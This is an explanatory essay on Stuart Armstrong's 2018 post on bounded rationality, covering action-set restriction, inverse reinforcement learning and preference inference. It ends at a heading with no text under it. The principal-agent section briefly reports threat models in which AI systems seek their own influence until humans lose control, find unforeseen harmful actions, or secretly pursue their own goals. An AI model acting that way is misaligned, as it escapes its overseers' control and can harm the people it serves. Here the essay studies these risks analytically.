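# Stuart Armstrong's "Bounded rationality abounds in models, not explicitly defined"

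## What Stuart Armstrong's post argues

*Bounded rationality abounds in models, not explicitly defined* (Armstrong, 2018) examines how economists and others represent the limits of human decision-making in their models. Stuart Armstrong published the short post on 11 December 2018 on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. He opens with an example: the night before, he did not patent a cure for all forms of cancer, although a sufficiently clever agent could probably work one out from basic physics and some easily available biology papers. He didn't because he couldn't find the cure, so an observer would be wrong to infer that he doesn't want cancer cured, or that he is too pathologically shy to want the money and fame.

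That condition is usually called bounded rationality, which means decision-making by an agent with limited knowledge, time and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s, when he wanted to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory with something closer to a real organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes economic man as someone who knows all his options, foresees perfectly what each would lead to, and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one.

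An action set is the list of actions available to an agent in a model. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, representing how much the agent values it. A fully rational agent picks the action in the set with the highest number, or the highest expected number if the results are uncertain. Its choice therefore depends on the set as well as on its values, so anyone inferring values from choices has to assume something about the set.

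Economists infer preferences from choices using revealed preference, the inference that a person prefers what they chose to what they could have chosen. Paul Samuelson, who pioneered the approach in 1938, wanted to define preferences as choices and drop mental states altogether. Economists have largely not followed him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The distinction matters here because, under Samuelson's definition, a person's choices could never differ from their preferences.

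The machine-learning counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe as inferring an agent's reward function from its observed actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and a closely related method in economics, dynamic discrete choice, both of which start by assuming that people are rational. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences. A route planner runs into the difficulty that Armstrong's post describes, though the post does not discuss IRL, because a driver who never takes the back road may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

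### From small menus to a missing definition

Armstrong observes that many economic models contain fully rational agents who choose from only a few goods or lotteries. These agents cannot invent a new technology, found a political movement, beg, befriend somebody who already owns what they want, or set up a GoFundMe page. Real people sometimes do these things. Leaving these options out has the same effect as a cognitive limit, because the agent behaves as if they had never occurred to it, though it still chooses perfectly among the rest. This is action-set restriction, in which the modeller represents an agent's limits by removing some of its possible actions and treats its choice among the remaining ones as rational.

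In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon explicitly distinguished the full set of alternatives open to an organism from the smaller subset that it "considers". In his chess example, eight moves by each player in the middle game allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 by looking only for lines that lead to clearly won positions. He also warned that a modeller who selects some constraints and rejects others makes implicit assumptions about what the agent controls. Armstrong's complaint is about models that include only the considered subset without saying so. An economist who models a choice between two lotteries usually isn't trying to describe which options people can think of, so it is easy to forget that the model contains an assumption about this.

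Armstrong sees nothing wrong with the restriction as long as the modeller remembers making it. He objects when such a model fits the data and somebody concludes that people really are fully rational, though he agrees with economists that humans are more rational than one might naively suppose. Careful economists can answer with Milton Friedman's "as if" method, in which a modeller who says that people behave as if they maximised utility concedes that they don't and claims only that the model's predictions are right.

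Work in choice theory supports Armstrong here better than his own post does. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study a person who picks her favourite from the options she notices. Without limits on what she might notice, any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any preference, because she might always have noticed only the option she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add a mild condition that removing an option she had not noticed must leave her attention unchanged. Even so, the model can explain any pattern of choices among three items. On four items it explains 324 of the 864 possible patterns, a count that Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, cite as a reason to look for stricter versions. A good fit is weak evidence for a theory that can accommodate so many patterns. It is better evidence when the economist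 fixes the menu in advance and assumes that people see all of it, but it then supports only the fairly modest claim that people rank those few items consistently.

Armstrong also worries that someone used to small action sets may come to think that an AI would have a similarly small one. He considers such a small set unlikely, because an intelligent robot walking around would have access to actions that no human has, possibly including some that humans could not easily imagine. This mistake differs from forgetting how many physically possible actions a list for people leaves out, because here the modeller takes a list that fitted people and treats it as complete for an AI.

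Armstrong ends with his main point, which is that restricting the action set can work well in toy models but is false about the world and about humans, so as models grow more sophisticated, modellers will eventually have to discard it and define bounded rationality properly. He thinks nobody will see the need for something better until they recognise that the practice is at once common, useful and wrong. The post does not supply the better definition, and it gives no example of a model that failed because its action set was too small. The claim that modellers will have to abandon the practice is a prediction, and the post offers little to persuade a reader who expects economists to keep getting decent answers from small action sets.

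### An agent that considers two actions out of three

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 10 to an agent, but the agent considers only the first two. It picks the one worth 2, which is the best option it considered but yields only 20% of the value available. An observer who assumes the agent considered all three would infer, by revealed preference, that the agent values the third action less than the second, when it actually values the third five times as much. The choice gives no information about the third action, because the agent would have made the same choice whether that action was worth 0 or 1,000.

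More data makes this worse. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value, so better actions are likelier but not certain. With a scale of 1, and still considering only two actions, it takes the second about 73% of the time and the first about 27%, and never takes the third. An observer who fits a three-action model to a long record of these choices will correctly estimate the difference between the first two values. But to explain why the agent never takes the third action, the observer has to lower that action's estimated value, and the best-fitting estimate has no lower limit.

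Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of somebody who reads only the first page of search results and picks the best item there, although the item they would have liked most is on a later page. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), the observer is a robot. A shopper notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packaging, and buys them. The robot assumes that the shopper also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts, and infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

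Freedman and colleagues then simulated similar errors in small grid worlds, varying how the robot's assumed list of options differed from the human's real one. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the changes in the robot's beliefs were usually too small to affect its actions. The largest losses came when each list contained options missing from the other and the best option was one the human lacked. In the most extreme case, the robot took the human's choice to be the worst one available and learned the opposite of the truth. The three-action example therefore shows how the inference can fail, but it is a poor guide to how often that failure causes a loss.

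Inattention also comes in degrees. Developers train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and under the standard statistical model, an even split implies that the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that raters can also split evenly when the difference is large but hard to notice. In one of Xing's constructed cases, most raters favour the better item in every pairing, but the standard method still ranks the second-best item first because raters see some differences much more clearly than others.

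### Are people barely better than random?

In the 2018 post, Armstrong wrote that humans, "in terms of achieving our goals, as compared with a rational agent", are "barely above agents acting randomly". In a follow-up post, he argued that asking whether humans are rational makes no sense until somebody specifies the comparison and the measure. He gave two measures that lead to opposite conclusions.

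One measure of rationality is the share of achievable value an agent obtains. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and an unboundedly rational agent scores 1. The unboundedly rational agent could derive cures for diseases from physics, make itself beloved with a media campaign, design drugs for its own happiness, or just program a superintelligence to arrange the world to its liking. Armstrong guesses that a human would score perhaps 10^-100 or less, which makes humans "stunningly irrational". Nobody could calculate such a figure, and he offers it only to convey the size of the gap.

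The other measure counts bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, dividing by the number of possible outcomes, and taking the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes gives a fraction of 2/8, or 2 bits. Armstrong supposes that walking to a door takes twenty actions, though it really takes far more, and credits the walker with at least twenty bits. This holds if each step offers at least two equally likely options and only one leads to the door, because a random agent would then reach the door at most once in 2^20 (about a million) attempts. The count is lower if many routes reach the door. By Armstrong's reckoning, a day of walking, eating, planning and talking adds up to thousands of bits, which makes humans "stunningly rational" by this measure.

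The measures can give very different results for the three-action agent. An agent that picked at random from all three actions would average about 4.3, so the agent that reliably collects 2 does worse than random on the value scale. On Yudkowsky's measure it scores about 0.6 bits out of a possible 1.6, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the one it got. The difference is partly due to the very short list of actions, from which a random agent picks the best one a third of the time. In the real world, almost no sequence of random movements cures cancer or even gets a person to the door, which is why Armstrong can place humans above random.

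Neither measure is satisfactory on its own. Bits depend only on rank, so a second-best outcome gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several attempts to account for the size of the differences and endorses none of them. One candidate fails when a terrible outcome with no chance of happening is added. Armstrong's share of value has a similar weakness with very good outcomes. Adding a fourth action worth 1,000 to the example reduces the agent's 20% to 0.2%, although the agent has not changed.

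The 2018 sentence still holds by the follow-up's standard, because it includes a comparison and, roughly, a measure. The remark beside it, that thinking of people as even "mostly rational" is a colossal error, looks too strong. By the same standard, "mostly rational" is an incomplete claim, and one natural way of completing it makes it true.

A commenter on the follow-up raised a different objection, that human intelligence has limits and people can be rational only within them. Armstrong replied that a phrase like that can mean anything and excuse any error, bias or failure. The commenter countered that nobody calls a man irrational for failing to fly away from a lion.

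The commenter's view is common. The definition on the Alignment Forum's *Bounded Rationality* page describes bounded rationality as "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality", which aims to explain why an agent's behaviour is in some sense the best that its resources allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists similarly think that boundedly rational agents turn out to maximise utility once the constraints are clear. Armstrong's reply has force exactly where the constraints are not clear. Before the lion turns up, anyone can confirm that people cannot fly. It is much harder to establish whether a person could have thought of some option, given another hour or a better teacher, and an observer who judges this from what the person did has assumed the answer.

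## Whether limiting the options is a good model of human limits

Armstrong calls restricting the action set an inaccurate model of both the world and humans. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI podcast AXRP, was more optimistic about it in the comments under Armstrong's post. He takes the action set to be the actions a person is considering, whatever else may be physically possible. On this reading, a model with two actions means that the person thought of only two, which is often true.

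Filan's reading handles Armstrong's example well. None of the actions Armstrong weighed that night would have cured cancer, so a model that lists only those actions predicts what he did without implying that he doesn't care about the disease. The model also separates what people want from what occurs to them, and psychologists can investigate what occurs to people directly, for instance by asking them to think aloud. Simon's chess player actually chooses from a short list, so adding the continuations he ignored would make the model describe him less accurately. Filan concedes that a modeller still has to explain why the list contains those actions and no others.

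Armstrong agreed that limiting the options captures some of how humans are limited. But he objected that people don't behave as if they had a list of fixed length and could consider everything on it equally easily. Usually they have a few obvious actions and many more that they could think of with some effort, and occasionally they do something completely unexpected. For example, someone locked out of her flat might think immediately of the spare key and the locksmith, but only ten minutes later of the neighbour's balcony. No fixed list describes her options correctly the whole time, because the balcony should be on it only after she has thought of it.

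Filan's answer was to let the list change over time and to make "try to think of more possible actions" one of the actions on it. Suppose the agent from the earlier example sees only the actions worth 1 and 2, and can give up 0.5 to think harder, with probability q of discovering the action worth 10. Thinking harder raises the value of its best option by 8q on average, so it should do so whenever q is above 1/16. But to work this out, the agent needs to know how likely it is to discover an action it hasn't thought of yet, and how much that action is worth.

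Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, raise the more general difficulty that an agent that subtracts the effort of thinking from the value of each option must solve a new optimisation problem, typically harder than the first. Solving that problem takes effort too, and so on without end. This is a serious objection to an agent that decides perfectly when to think, but a weaker one to Filan, who can suppose that people decide crudely, looking for more options when the ones they have seem bad and stopping when they get bored. Ortega and colleagues accept that agents can reason about their own reasoning, and deny only that this gives a formal definition of bounded rationality. Filan would still have to explain where the crude rule comes from, and he himself called modelling the discovery of actions "a pretty daunting task".

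Another commenter asked whether a simpler measure would work, such as the number of computations behind an answer. Armstrong thought a measure for humans would have to be much more complicated and include how complex people find an action and when they look for alternatives.

### Making unusual actions costly

Jan Kulveit, who co-founded a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), thought a good method already existed. He recommended information-theoretic bounded rationality, which he would "almost say" was the right way to do it.

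In this theory, which Ortega and colleagues set out in full, the agent starts with a prior p0, the probabilities with which it would choose each action if it didn't deliberate. Deliberation moves the probabilities towards better actions, at a cost that grows with the distance moved. Writing U(a) for the value of action a, the agent picks the new probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p0(a)).

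The first sum is the expected value of the choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p0, which is zero when the two are the same. The number β sets how cheap deliberation is. Maximising the expression, with the probabilities required to add up to one, gives

p(a) = p0(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p0(a) exp(βU(a)) over all the actions. When β is zero, the agent follows its prior. When every action has the same prior, the formula describes the Boltzmann-rational agent of the previous section.

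The logarithm comes from a model of search in which an agent draws options at random until it finds one that is good enough. If a fraction f of the options are good enough, the agent needs 1/f draws on average. Only a logarithm meets Ortega and colleagues' requirement that the effort of successive narrowings add up, so that narrowing the options to a quarter takes as much effort as halving them twice.

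Restricting the action set is a special case of the formula, in which p0 is zero for every action outside the list and β is very large. Actions outside the list have a probability of zero however valuable they are, because the formula multiplies their exponential by zero. For two listed actions a and b, the ratio of probabilities is p0(a)/p0(b) times exp(β(U(a) − U(b))). If a is better, this ratio grows without limit as β rises, so an agent with a very large β takes the best listed action almost every time. A modeller who restricts the action set is in effect assuming that thinking about some actions takes no effort and that thinking about the others takes infinite effort.

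Priors between those extremes can represent the people Armstrong described. Take the three actions worth 1, 2 and 10, with β equal to 1 and priors of about 0.9, 0.1 and one in a billion. The agent chooses them with probabilities of about 0.77, 0.23 and 0.000007. Deliberation has raised the best action's probability from one in a billion to about one in 145,000, but the agent still almost never takes it. If β rises to 3, the agent takes it more than 99% of the time. With a prior of zero, the agent would never take it at any β, so a short list of options cannot represent somebody who would find the better option by thinking harder.

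The theory is less convincing as an account of how people deliberate. In Ortega and colleagues' simplest procedure, the agent draws an action from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)), where U* is at least the value of the best action available, and repeats this until it accepts one. They simulated a choice among a million options and found that the value obtained levelled off as search effort increased. The effort needed doesn't depend on the number of options, provided the spread of values stays the same, which is an advantage over checking every option. But the three-action agent, with β at 1 and U* at 10, would need about 6,900 draws on average, nearly all of them repeats of the same two obvious actions. It would also need an upper limit on the value of an action it may never have thought of. The formula could still describe people's choices correctly even if they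 don't reach them this way.

The larger gap is that the theory takes the prior as given. An observer who knows the three-action agent's prior and its β can calculate the exact differences between the actions' values from how often the agent takes each one. An observer who wrongly assumes equal priors will conclude that the second action is worth 1.2 less than the first and the third 11.6 less, when the second is worth 1 more and the third 9 more.

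*Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (2018) gives one answer to where the prior comes from. An agent's best prior is the average of its choices across all the situations it faces, because this minimizes the average amount of deliberation it needs. This is plausible for commuting or cooking, but it doesn't help with inventions, because an action the agent has never taken has a prior probability of zero, and deliberation can't raise a probability of zero.

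Kulveit offers another partial answer in his interview with Filan, where they discuss active inference, a neuroscience theory in which people act to make their predictions come true. He guesses that evolution fixes a few expectations, such as a normal body temperature, and that people learn the rest from experience. In this theory, even a learned expectation, such as wearing a sweater in the cold, works like a goal. If priors are like this, they already contain some of what the person wants, so an observer cannot treat them as a record of only what came to mind. Ortega and colleagues allow the same ambiguity in their model of search, where an agent may never inspect an option because it knows the option is bad or because it has no access to it. The observer wants to know which of these reasons explains why the driver never takes the back road.

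Kulveit's proposal describes human limits better than a list does, but it doesn't fill the gap that Filan admitted. The modeller now has to explain the number assigned to each action, instead of why some actions are on the list.

### Which mistakes about the options do harm

An observer who accepts Filan's reading needs to know which options the person was considering. Simulations by Freedman and colleagues show which mistakes about those options matter most. The simulations used four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal square. A simulated human knew the true reward function and picked the best route on its list of options. A robot saw that route, assumed a different list, inferred how much the human cared about lava and journey time, and used this to plan its own route. The loss is how much more reward the robot would have earned had it known the human's list. It can be negative, because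 a wrong list sometimes leads to a better guess.

Freedman and colleagues generated 24 cases of each of five kinds of mistake. In the table, a longer list contains everything on the human's list and more, a shorter list contains only part of it, and an overlapping list contains part of it and something else.

| The robot's assumed list | Human's list included the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
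| Shorter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer | Yes | −0.04 |
| Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer | No | 0.23 |
| Overlapping | No | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that if the human would choose the same route from either list, swapping the human's list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. This is why the first two rows mirror each other. When both arrangements are equally likely, the losses and gains average to zero, although single cases can still go well or badly.

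When the human lacked the best option, the robot wrongly concludes that the human rejected it. A longer list limits the damage because it still includes the routes the human actually rejected, so the robot can tell that the chosen route was better than those. An overlapping list may omit those routes, and the loss in one such case reached 24.7.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should therefore err towards long lists. This advice is sensible but less reassuring outside a grid world. If Armstrong is right about how much people fail to think of, the best possible action is hardly ever on anybody's list, so the three harmless rows of the table will rarely apply. Long lists also make errors harder to detect, because a robot whose list includes everything never sees a person do something that isn't on it. A robot whose list is too short sometimes does, and can then fall back on a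 safe default.

A robot can misread a human's choice if it assumes the human considered even one option that they didn't. In a fifth grid, the human considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot therefore treated the human's long trip through lava as a deliberate choice over that route, and lost 0.67 as a result.

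These experiments cannot settle the argument between Filan and Armstrong, because Freedman and colleagues assumed Filan's view when designing them. Each simulated human has a definite list of options and always picks the best one. The researchers also drew most of the lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

Developers who train language models on comparisons avoid part of the problem. Freedman and colleagues treat a person who compares two items as choosing between just those two, and here the developer knows the options because the developer supplied them. Nobody will mistakenly infer that the rater rejected some third answer. But the comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. A rater may also fail to notice how the two answers differ, which is the weakness Xing's work on attention exposes.

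### When the agent may think of more than the modeller

Armstrong's warning that small action sets could mislead people about AI applies to a well-developed branch of economics. In a principal-agent model, a principal delegates work to an agent whose knowledge and actions she can't fully observe. The agent can exploit this to get more than the principal would otherwise have had to pay. Economists call the excess an agency rent.

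The economist Robin Hanson used these models to argue against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that increasingly capable AI systems would pursue easily measured goals and their own influence until people lost control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that research on agency had not found that smarter agents cause more problems. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents earn only modest rents. He also doubted that more capable advisers would leave a child monarch worse off.

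In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong answered with examples of monarchs whose protectors had turned on them, including Edward V of England, whom Richard III deposed and probably had killed. He argued that Hanson's case depends on institutions strong enough to punish agents who betray their principals. A commenter pointed out that such examples prove little unless advisers deposed child monarchs more often than adult ones. Another suspected that the economists' models give agents unlimited rationality but very few possible actions, and so represent neither limited nor unlimited agents realistically. The 2018 post makes the same complaint. If a model only lets an agent work or shirk, the agent can't depose the king, however well it reasons.

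In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), which links to Armstrong's 2018 post, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found that the vast majority of principal-agent models give the principal perfect knowledge of the agent's action set. But many AI safety researchers worry about accidents in which a system thinks of a harmful action that its designers did not foresee, and Carlier and Davidson expect an AI's action set to expand as it becomes more intelligent. Most of the models rule out this danger by assumption, so they aren't evidence that it is small. Despite an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

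The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such an accident would be easy to model. In the model, a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide. The principal believes that capturing and storing the gas is the only way to do this, and never thinks of a chemical reaction that would remove the gas but also kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists may have neglected these models because the conclusion is so immediate. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing literature provides little evidence for or against either Christiano's scenario or the accident scenario. They thought new models could help estimate how much rent AI systems might extract, but saw little promise in modelling accidents, because the modeller would have to guess which actions a superintelligent system might take.

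Hanson objected in the comments that his view had been overstated. He had said only that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. Another comment disputed the conclusion itself, on the grounds that real employers are unaware of many things their employees could do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much. One reply was that such models teach little because their results follow directly from their assumptions, and the response was that the same is true of supply and demand.

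That is a fair point against dismissing a model for being simple. But economists can measure prices and quantities, whereas a model of AI accidents needs the probability that a system will find a harmful action nobody listed, and that probability is what is in dispute. Hanson can reasonably ask for an argument that AI systems will find such actions, but models that leave those actions out don't give him much support for the view that the systems won't find them.

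Researchers still apply the framework to AI. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on principal-agent theory and the law of agency, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends the approach for language-model agents that secretly pursue their own goals. These models were designed to handle hidden information and conflicting goals. Unforeseen actions are harder to handle, because a principal can't write a contract term about something she hasn't thought of. One branch of the literature studies how a principal should restrict what an agent may do, which for an AI would mean confining it. Carlier and Davidson note that this work assumes the restriction will hold.

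Filan's defence of short lists is also weaker for AI. A modeller can start by guessing that another person is considering the options she would think of in the same position. She has much less reason to trust that guess when the agent is a machine, which may consider options no human would.

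## How unstated assumptions affect the inference of values from behaviour

An observer who knew exactly which options a person was considering would still have to decide how well the person chooses among them. Someone who takes the slow road may like the scenery or may have misjudged the traffic. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people are optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such an assumption, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

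They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors, and turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. The observer then has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. Such a planner exists for every reward function, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives.

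A driver takes the motorway on dry days and the back road on wet ones. The natural explanation is that she wants to get to work quickly and safely, and perhaps overestimates the danger of a wet motorway. Three cruder explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, fit her behaviour equally well.

| Her planner | Reward for the route she takes | Reward for the other route | What an AI maximising that reward would do |
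|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Keep her on her present routes |
| Ignores reward | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Switch her to the other route every day |

She makes no mistakes in the first two rows and one every morning in the third. Reversing the natural explanation gives a fourth, in which she wants slow, dangerous journeys but plans so badly that she gets fast, safe ones.

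Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew about milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two reward functions can also recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a rational agent in enough environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that sufficiently varied environments let a learned reward transfer to new ones even when the observer hasn't fully identified it. Variety doesn't help if the agent's rationality is unknown, because a planner that ignores reward can reproduce the agent's behaviour in every environment.

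An AI also cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously, where regret is the difference between the value it could have obtained and the value it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. This result concerns the worst case, and an observer with reason to think some reward functions are more likely than others might do better.

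### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended explanation

Scientists face a similar problem because countless theories fit any set of data. They deal with it partly by preferring simple theories, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

Anyone who has a pair that fits the behaviour can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, a few lines turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the second row of the table, the programmer only has to add "return this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. Writing p_π for that planner, this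 gives, for every pair (p, R) that fits,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the small cost of the extra lines. The same holds for the other two rows. The reversed explanation needs only a change of sign in the planner and another in the reward function, so it is about as complex as the original.

The size of c depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is only one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic operations in the argument be short to write, which seems fair.

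They conjecture, but don't prove, the remaining step, that the intended explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that the intended explanation has to contain so much detail about people's mistakes. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats anchoring as a mistake has to specify its size for each product and each person. The degenerate explanations don't need this detail, because they treat people as always right or always wrong.

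Judgements about rationality also vary. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers can know everything a person does and still disagree about which actions are mistakes, the behaviour alone doesn't determine which ones are.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs a normative assumption, one that nobody can derive from behaviour, about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one can't infer what ought to be from what is. People routinely agree about what others want and what mistakes others make, so they must already share such assumptions.

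### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

A writer on LessWrong accepted that the degenerate pairs are simple but disputed the conjecture. The writer argued that human behaviour comes from a messy brain, so any program that reproduces it will be long. The intended explanation could be long and still be the shortest such program. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended explanation plus a few extra lines, and a search for the simplest pair would find the intended one first. The writer added that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would undermine physics too. One can explain the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens, yet most people trust Occam's razor to find better laws.

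Armstrong replied that the intended pair yields both the behaviour and the size of the mistake in every situation. He compared two compressed files, one of which unpacks into a picture and the other into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture follows easily from the first. The writer answered that this assumed its conclusion, because if the intended pair is the shortest way to produce the behaviour, including the information about mistakes adds no length. Armstrong granted that a simple way of deriving the mistakes from the behaviour might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that there is none.

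Another commenter said they would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drives their behaviour. If they don't, the shortest program that predicts a person probably doesn't divide into a planner and a reward function, and there is no reason to expect the intended pair to be the simplest. The writer of the objection suspected something similar, and thought Occam's razor was probably insufficient even though the paper hadn't shown it.

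The objection seems right, because the paper's arguments for its conjecture show that the intended explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives. However, the objection gives no positive reason to think the intended explanation is the simplest, and it barely addresses the reversed one. Whether the intended or the reversed explanation is a few symbols shorter could depend on whether the programmer writes planners that maximise reward or minimise cost, which is no basis for deciding whether the driver wants to arrive alive.

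The comparison with physics also fails in practice. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, because their predictions never differ. Two explanations of a person can also predict the same actions forever, but an AI that maximises the wrong reward function will do very different things. A commenter suggested that a man might drink coffee only because he can't wake up without it, and would prefer to drink less. The commenter's other explanation was that he might want heroin, since he would act as if he wanted it once he had tried it, and his mistake is not having tried it.

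### A random number or a taste for nuts

In February 2019 Armstrong gave an example of a possible normative assumption. A simplified person watches a film scene and then says how much he would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character who is wondering what to pay spins a wheel, which lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar, revealing whether it contains nuts. The person offers £1 after seeing the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after seeing the high number or the bar with nuts.

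Most people would call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste. The behaviour doesn't support this distinction, because in each case a detail of the film raises the price from £1 to £3.

Armstrong therefore considers the person's internal structure, which he models as two parts, a modeller and an assessor. Both see the film and hear the question. The modeller works out which facts matter and sends them to the assessor, which returns a price for the modeller to announce. After the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question of what the bar is worth, but the number still affects the price because the assessor saw the film too. After the other scene, the modeller sends the question and whether the bar contains nuts.

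The normative assumption is that anything the modeller doesn't send is irrelevant to the person's reward function. The number on the wheel changed the price even though the modeller didn't send it, so its effect is a bias. The modeller did send the fact about nuts, so its effect is probably a preference.

Armstrong then describes a second agent that offers the same prices, but its modeller sends the number on the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, this agent has a preference about random numbers and an irrational bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts that conclusion, though he wouldn't call the agent human.

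The example shows that an observer can use an agent's internal workings to distinguish cases that behaviour alone can't separate, but only if the observer already has a rule for interpreting those workings. Even a complete diagram of the mechanism wouldn't supply the rule. Armstrong has pointed out elsewhere that, given a diagram of an agent without labels, an observer might be able to swap "knowledge" and "preferences" without contradicting anything in it. The rule in the chocolate example is also doubtful for real people. Somebody may pay less for a bar because of a faint stale smell that he never consciously notices. This would count as a bias under the rule, although he surely prefers fresh chocolate.

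### How researchers put their own judgement into a model

Even if neither behaviour nor simplicity separates preferences from mistakes, people manage to do so every day. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong argues that they can do this because they use much the same mental machinery to judge one another as to judge themselves. Nearly everyone agrees that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong therefore proposes a second normative assumption, that one human's model of another is informative about the other's preferences and rationality.

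Armstrong argues that researchers, being human, often apply this assumption without noticing. They choose the scenarios and adjust the formal model until the agent looks human. In his example, they assume that an agent is nearly rational when it has few actions to choose from, but not when it has many.

Unstated assumptions connect the 2018 post on bounded rationality to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Suppose a researcher assumes that a driver is Boltzmann-rational and lists three routes. The researcher will infer that she prefers the one she usually takes, which sounds reasonable. If the list contained everything a person could physically do, including whatever actions would cure cancer, the same assumption would imply that Armstrong didn't want cancer cured. The researcher knows this is absurd from being human, not from the data, and so shortens the list. Restricting the action set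 in this way adds the researcher's knowledge to the model without stating it.

Armstrong asks researchers to make clear that they are projecting their own view of human rationality onto the agent, which is different from tuning an image classifier to make fewer errors. He compares this to a programmer whose clickbait filter wrongly removes an article. The programmer says the article obviously isn't clickbait and fixes the "bug", but the correction comes from the programmer's own values. Such corrections tend to work because people's values are so similar.

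It is uncertain how much researchers would have to spell out. In the optimistic case described in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), a few labelled examples are enough. One label Armstrong suggests is that people often don't think of courses of action they have never seen before, which turns the point of the 2018 post into an explicit assumption. Such labels could let an AI begin to read psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want, rather than only as more behaviour. Without them, an AI could explain a person's remark that she would be exercising if she were more rational as just another thing she chose to say.

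In the pessimistic case, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Anchoring, for example, looks more like a taste than like hindsight bias. The AI would then learn categories that fit the labelled examples but misclassify other cases. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the categories would be poorly defined. A commenter suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias that affects one may not affect the other. Armstrong found this useful. It would reduce the number of assumptions, although somebody would still have to decide whether to trust behaviour or approval when they conflict.

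### Learning the biases from data

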